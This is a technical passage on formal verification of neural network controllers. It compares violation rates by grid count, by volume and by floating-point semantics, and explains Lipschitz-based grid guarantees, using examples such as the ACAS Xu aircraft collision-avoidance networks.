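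Some records also contain continuous fields. Weighted model integration handles these records by counting over the discrete fields and measuring volume over the continuous ones, in a single sum. An example adapted from Morettin and colleagues has one yes/no field and two real-valued fields, x and y, between 0 and 1. Suppose the rule is broken when the answer is "yes" and x + y is greater than 1. The violating area is 1/2 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If both answers are equally common, the violation rate is 25%, and if only a tenth of the answers are "yes", it is 5%.

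### Sensor readings with a known resolution

Sensors measure continuous quantities but report rounded values. The robot from the beginning, for example, has a single frontal laser that reports distances in steps of 0.01. When the true distance is between 0.01 and 0.05, the network can receive only five different readings.

Suppose the network wrongly drives forward at every input from 0.043 up. The only affected reading is 0.05, so the rate is 20% by count. By volume over the network's inputs, it is 17.5%. But the robot's owner cares about the share of true distances that lead to the mistake. If the sensor rounds to the nearest step, these are the distances from 0.045 to 0.05, or 12.5% of the range. This figure is also a volume, but for the sensor and network together. We can compute it exactly by weighting each violating reading by the range of distances that produce it.

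Measuring by volume ignores the sensor's resolution, so it can also count violations that never happen. A network that fails only on inputs between 0.041 and 0.049 has a violation rate of 20% by volume, but this robot will never make the mistake because its sensor never reports those values. If the resolution were 0.0001, there would be 401 possible readings, and the rates by count and by volume would nearly agree.

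A count should use the grid of possible sensor readings, which may differ from the grid of network inputs. If software averages ten readings from a sensor with a step of 0.01, the network's input can be any multiple of 0.001. Bak and Tran's model of ACAS Xu calculates distance and angle from the aircraft's positions, using a square root and an arctangent. If the positions are multiples of 250 feet, the possible distances are 0, 250, 354, 500, 559 and so on. Because these are unevenly spaced, an even grid over distance would be wrong, and a count has to run the conversion and the network together on each possible reading.

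### A simulated physical state

Engineers simulate an aircraft or a robot to learn about a physical system whose position and speed vary continuously. The simulator stores these values as floating-point numbers, whose spacing has nothing to do with the physical system. Bak and Tran put the intruder at position (0, 0), where floats are densest, so a float count would give almost all its weight to aircraft in practically the same place.

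An even grid is also a poor fit because the system's states don't stay on it. An aircraft that starts at a grid point and flies at an angle for a second will usually end up between grid points. Bak and Tran therefore follow whole polytopes of states backwards in time and round only the network's inputs.

They prove that repeatedly halving the rounding steps will either make the rounded system safe or find a real failure of the original system. The main part of the proof assumes that every starting state in some small ball leads to a near-collision under the same sequence of commands. The final states then also fill a region with positive volume, so a fine enough partition has a whole cell inside that region. If the failures don't fill any such region, the proof relies on there being only finitely many 32-bit floats. So even though the method is based on rounding, its practical guarantee applies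 to failures with positive volume.

Refinement found such a failure when the controlled aircraft flew between 950 and 1,000 feet per second. The rounded system was unsafe in that range, and smaller rounding steps revealed a near-collision in the original system at 964.1 feet per second. In 150 million random simulations of aircraft approaching each other vertically, the fastest controlled aircraft in any near-collision flew at 343 feet per second. A violation rate by volume can therefore be low even when failures exist at speeds where sampling finds none.

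### What does a result of zero prove?

Zero violations can mean four different things, depending on how someone obtained the result.

| Result | What it rules out | What is still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Grid count of 0 | violations at the grid points | violations between them |
| Volume of exactly 0 | violating regions with positive volume | isolated violating points, lines and surfaces |
| UNSAT over the reals | every violation in the real-number model | violations caused by rounding in the deployed network |
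| No violations when the deployed software runs on every possible input | every violation in that environment | violations on other hardware or software |

The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) warns that replacing a continuous input space with a discrete one can miss violations unless the grid is fine enough. This isn't a problem for 8-bit images, because no valid input lies between the grid points. For continuous inputs, a limit on how fast the network's output changes can rule out violations between the points.

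Suppose that moving the input by a distance s changes the output f by at most L · s, and that every input is within a distance r of some grid point. Then

smallest f over all inputs ≥ smallest f over the grid − L · r

If outputs below 0 are violations and every grid point has an output of at least L · r, no input violates the property. Here L is a Lipschitz constant of the network, and r is h√d/2 for an even grid with spacing h in d dimensions. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) contains a theorem of this kind for grid search. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) uses the same idea to estimate how far an image is from the nearest misclassified one.

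The argument requires the outputs at the grid points to exceed the threshold by a margin, so a count of zero violations is not enough. The shifted strip had no violations on the grid with h = 0.01, but the smallest output there was 0.001, which is less than L · r = 0.01. The test therefore gives no guarantee, and violations do fill 0.8% of the square.

The time a grid check takes depends heavily on L. For a network with five inputs, a true L of 10 and outputs that never fall below 0.1, the grid needs about 18 billion points, which one core could check in a little over two hours. If the best available estimate of L is 100, the grid needs 100,000 times as many points, and the check takes about 25 years.

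Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) verify controllers for continuous physical systems in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*. They train a second network that gives each state a danger score, and they must prove that the score falls on average with every step until the system reaches its goal. They check this at grid points, with a safety margin proportional to the grid spacing and a Lipschitz constant. Computing the smallest valid constant exactly is intractable, so verifiers use upper estimates, which are often loose.

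Proving a success probability of 99.9999% requires the original kind of score to rise from at most 1 at the starting states to at least a million at the unsafe ones. Badings and colleagues use the score's logarithm, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. This lowers the minimum steepness by a factor of about 72,000, so a much coarser grid can be enough. They also refine the grid only where the margin is too small.

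Some systems have no finite L. In ACAS Xu, the angle to an intruder behind the aircraft jumps from −π to π when the intruder crosses the centre line. Bak and Tran found a near-collision in which the command switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn at this jump, and they consider the jump a likely cause. A grid proof would have to treat the two sides of the jump separately.

If the network is continuous, the inputs form an ordinary box and the rule is strict, such as "output below 0", then no violation is isolated, so a volume of exactly 0 implies UNSAT. Morettin and colleagues note that requiring a probability of 1 gives ordinary yes-or-no verification, but this is true only when isolated violations can't occur or don't matter.

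An estimated volume of 0.00% is much weaker. In a unit cube with five inputs, a violating ball with a radius of 0.01 takes up about 0.00000005% of the volume. A region that small may be enough for an attacker who can choose the inputs.

An UNSAT result over the reals covers every grid point and every floating-point number in the region, because they are all real numbers. Szász and colleagues define a stricter test for deployed networks. If the order of operations can vary, each input has a set of possible outputs, and all of them must obey the rule. They know of no verifier that guarantees this.

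In VNN-LIB 2.0, a user who declares inputs as "real" accepts that the verdict may be wrong for the network as it runs. Declaring them as float32 makes the question about the deployed network, but the question's exact meaning then depends on ONNX, the file format that stores the network. ONNX doesn't formally define what its operations compute. According to Roy and colleagues, a working group has been writing a formal definition for part of the format since 2024 but has not announced a release date.

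### Is the assumption of discrete inputs "without loss of generality"?

Marzari and colleagues assumed discrete inputs "without loss of generality" in 2023. In mathematics, this phrase means that proving a special case is enough because the general case follows from it. Whether the phrase is justified here depends on the claim.

A proof for 0/1 inputs is enough to show that grid counting is hard in the worst case, because a method that could count violations on any grid could also count them for 0/1 inputs. The hardness of computing volume doesn't follow from that proof, and proving it requires a different network.

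The assumption is also reasonable for violation rates on a fine, even grid. With five inputs and a spacing of 10⁻⁷, the bound by Ge and colleagues limits the error to about 0.0001 percentage points for each convex piece of the violating region, so a thousand pieces would shift the rate by at most 0.1 points. At that spacing, the difference between count and volume is unlikely to matter for most control networks with a few inputs, though nobody can guarantee this without knowing the shape of the region.

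The assumption fails for raw counts, because they change whenever the grid spacing changes. It also fails for regions thin enough to fit between grid points, and for floating-point numbers, where the rate doesn't approach the volume.

In their later paper on safe regions, Marzari and colleagues make the resolution, ε, part of the problem. They ask for non-overlapping boxes that lie inside the safe region, have sides of at least ε, and leave as little of the region uncovered as possible. This makes it clear that an answer at one resolution may not hold at others. The 2023 definition could likewise include the grid spacing h alongside the network and the property.
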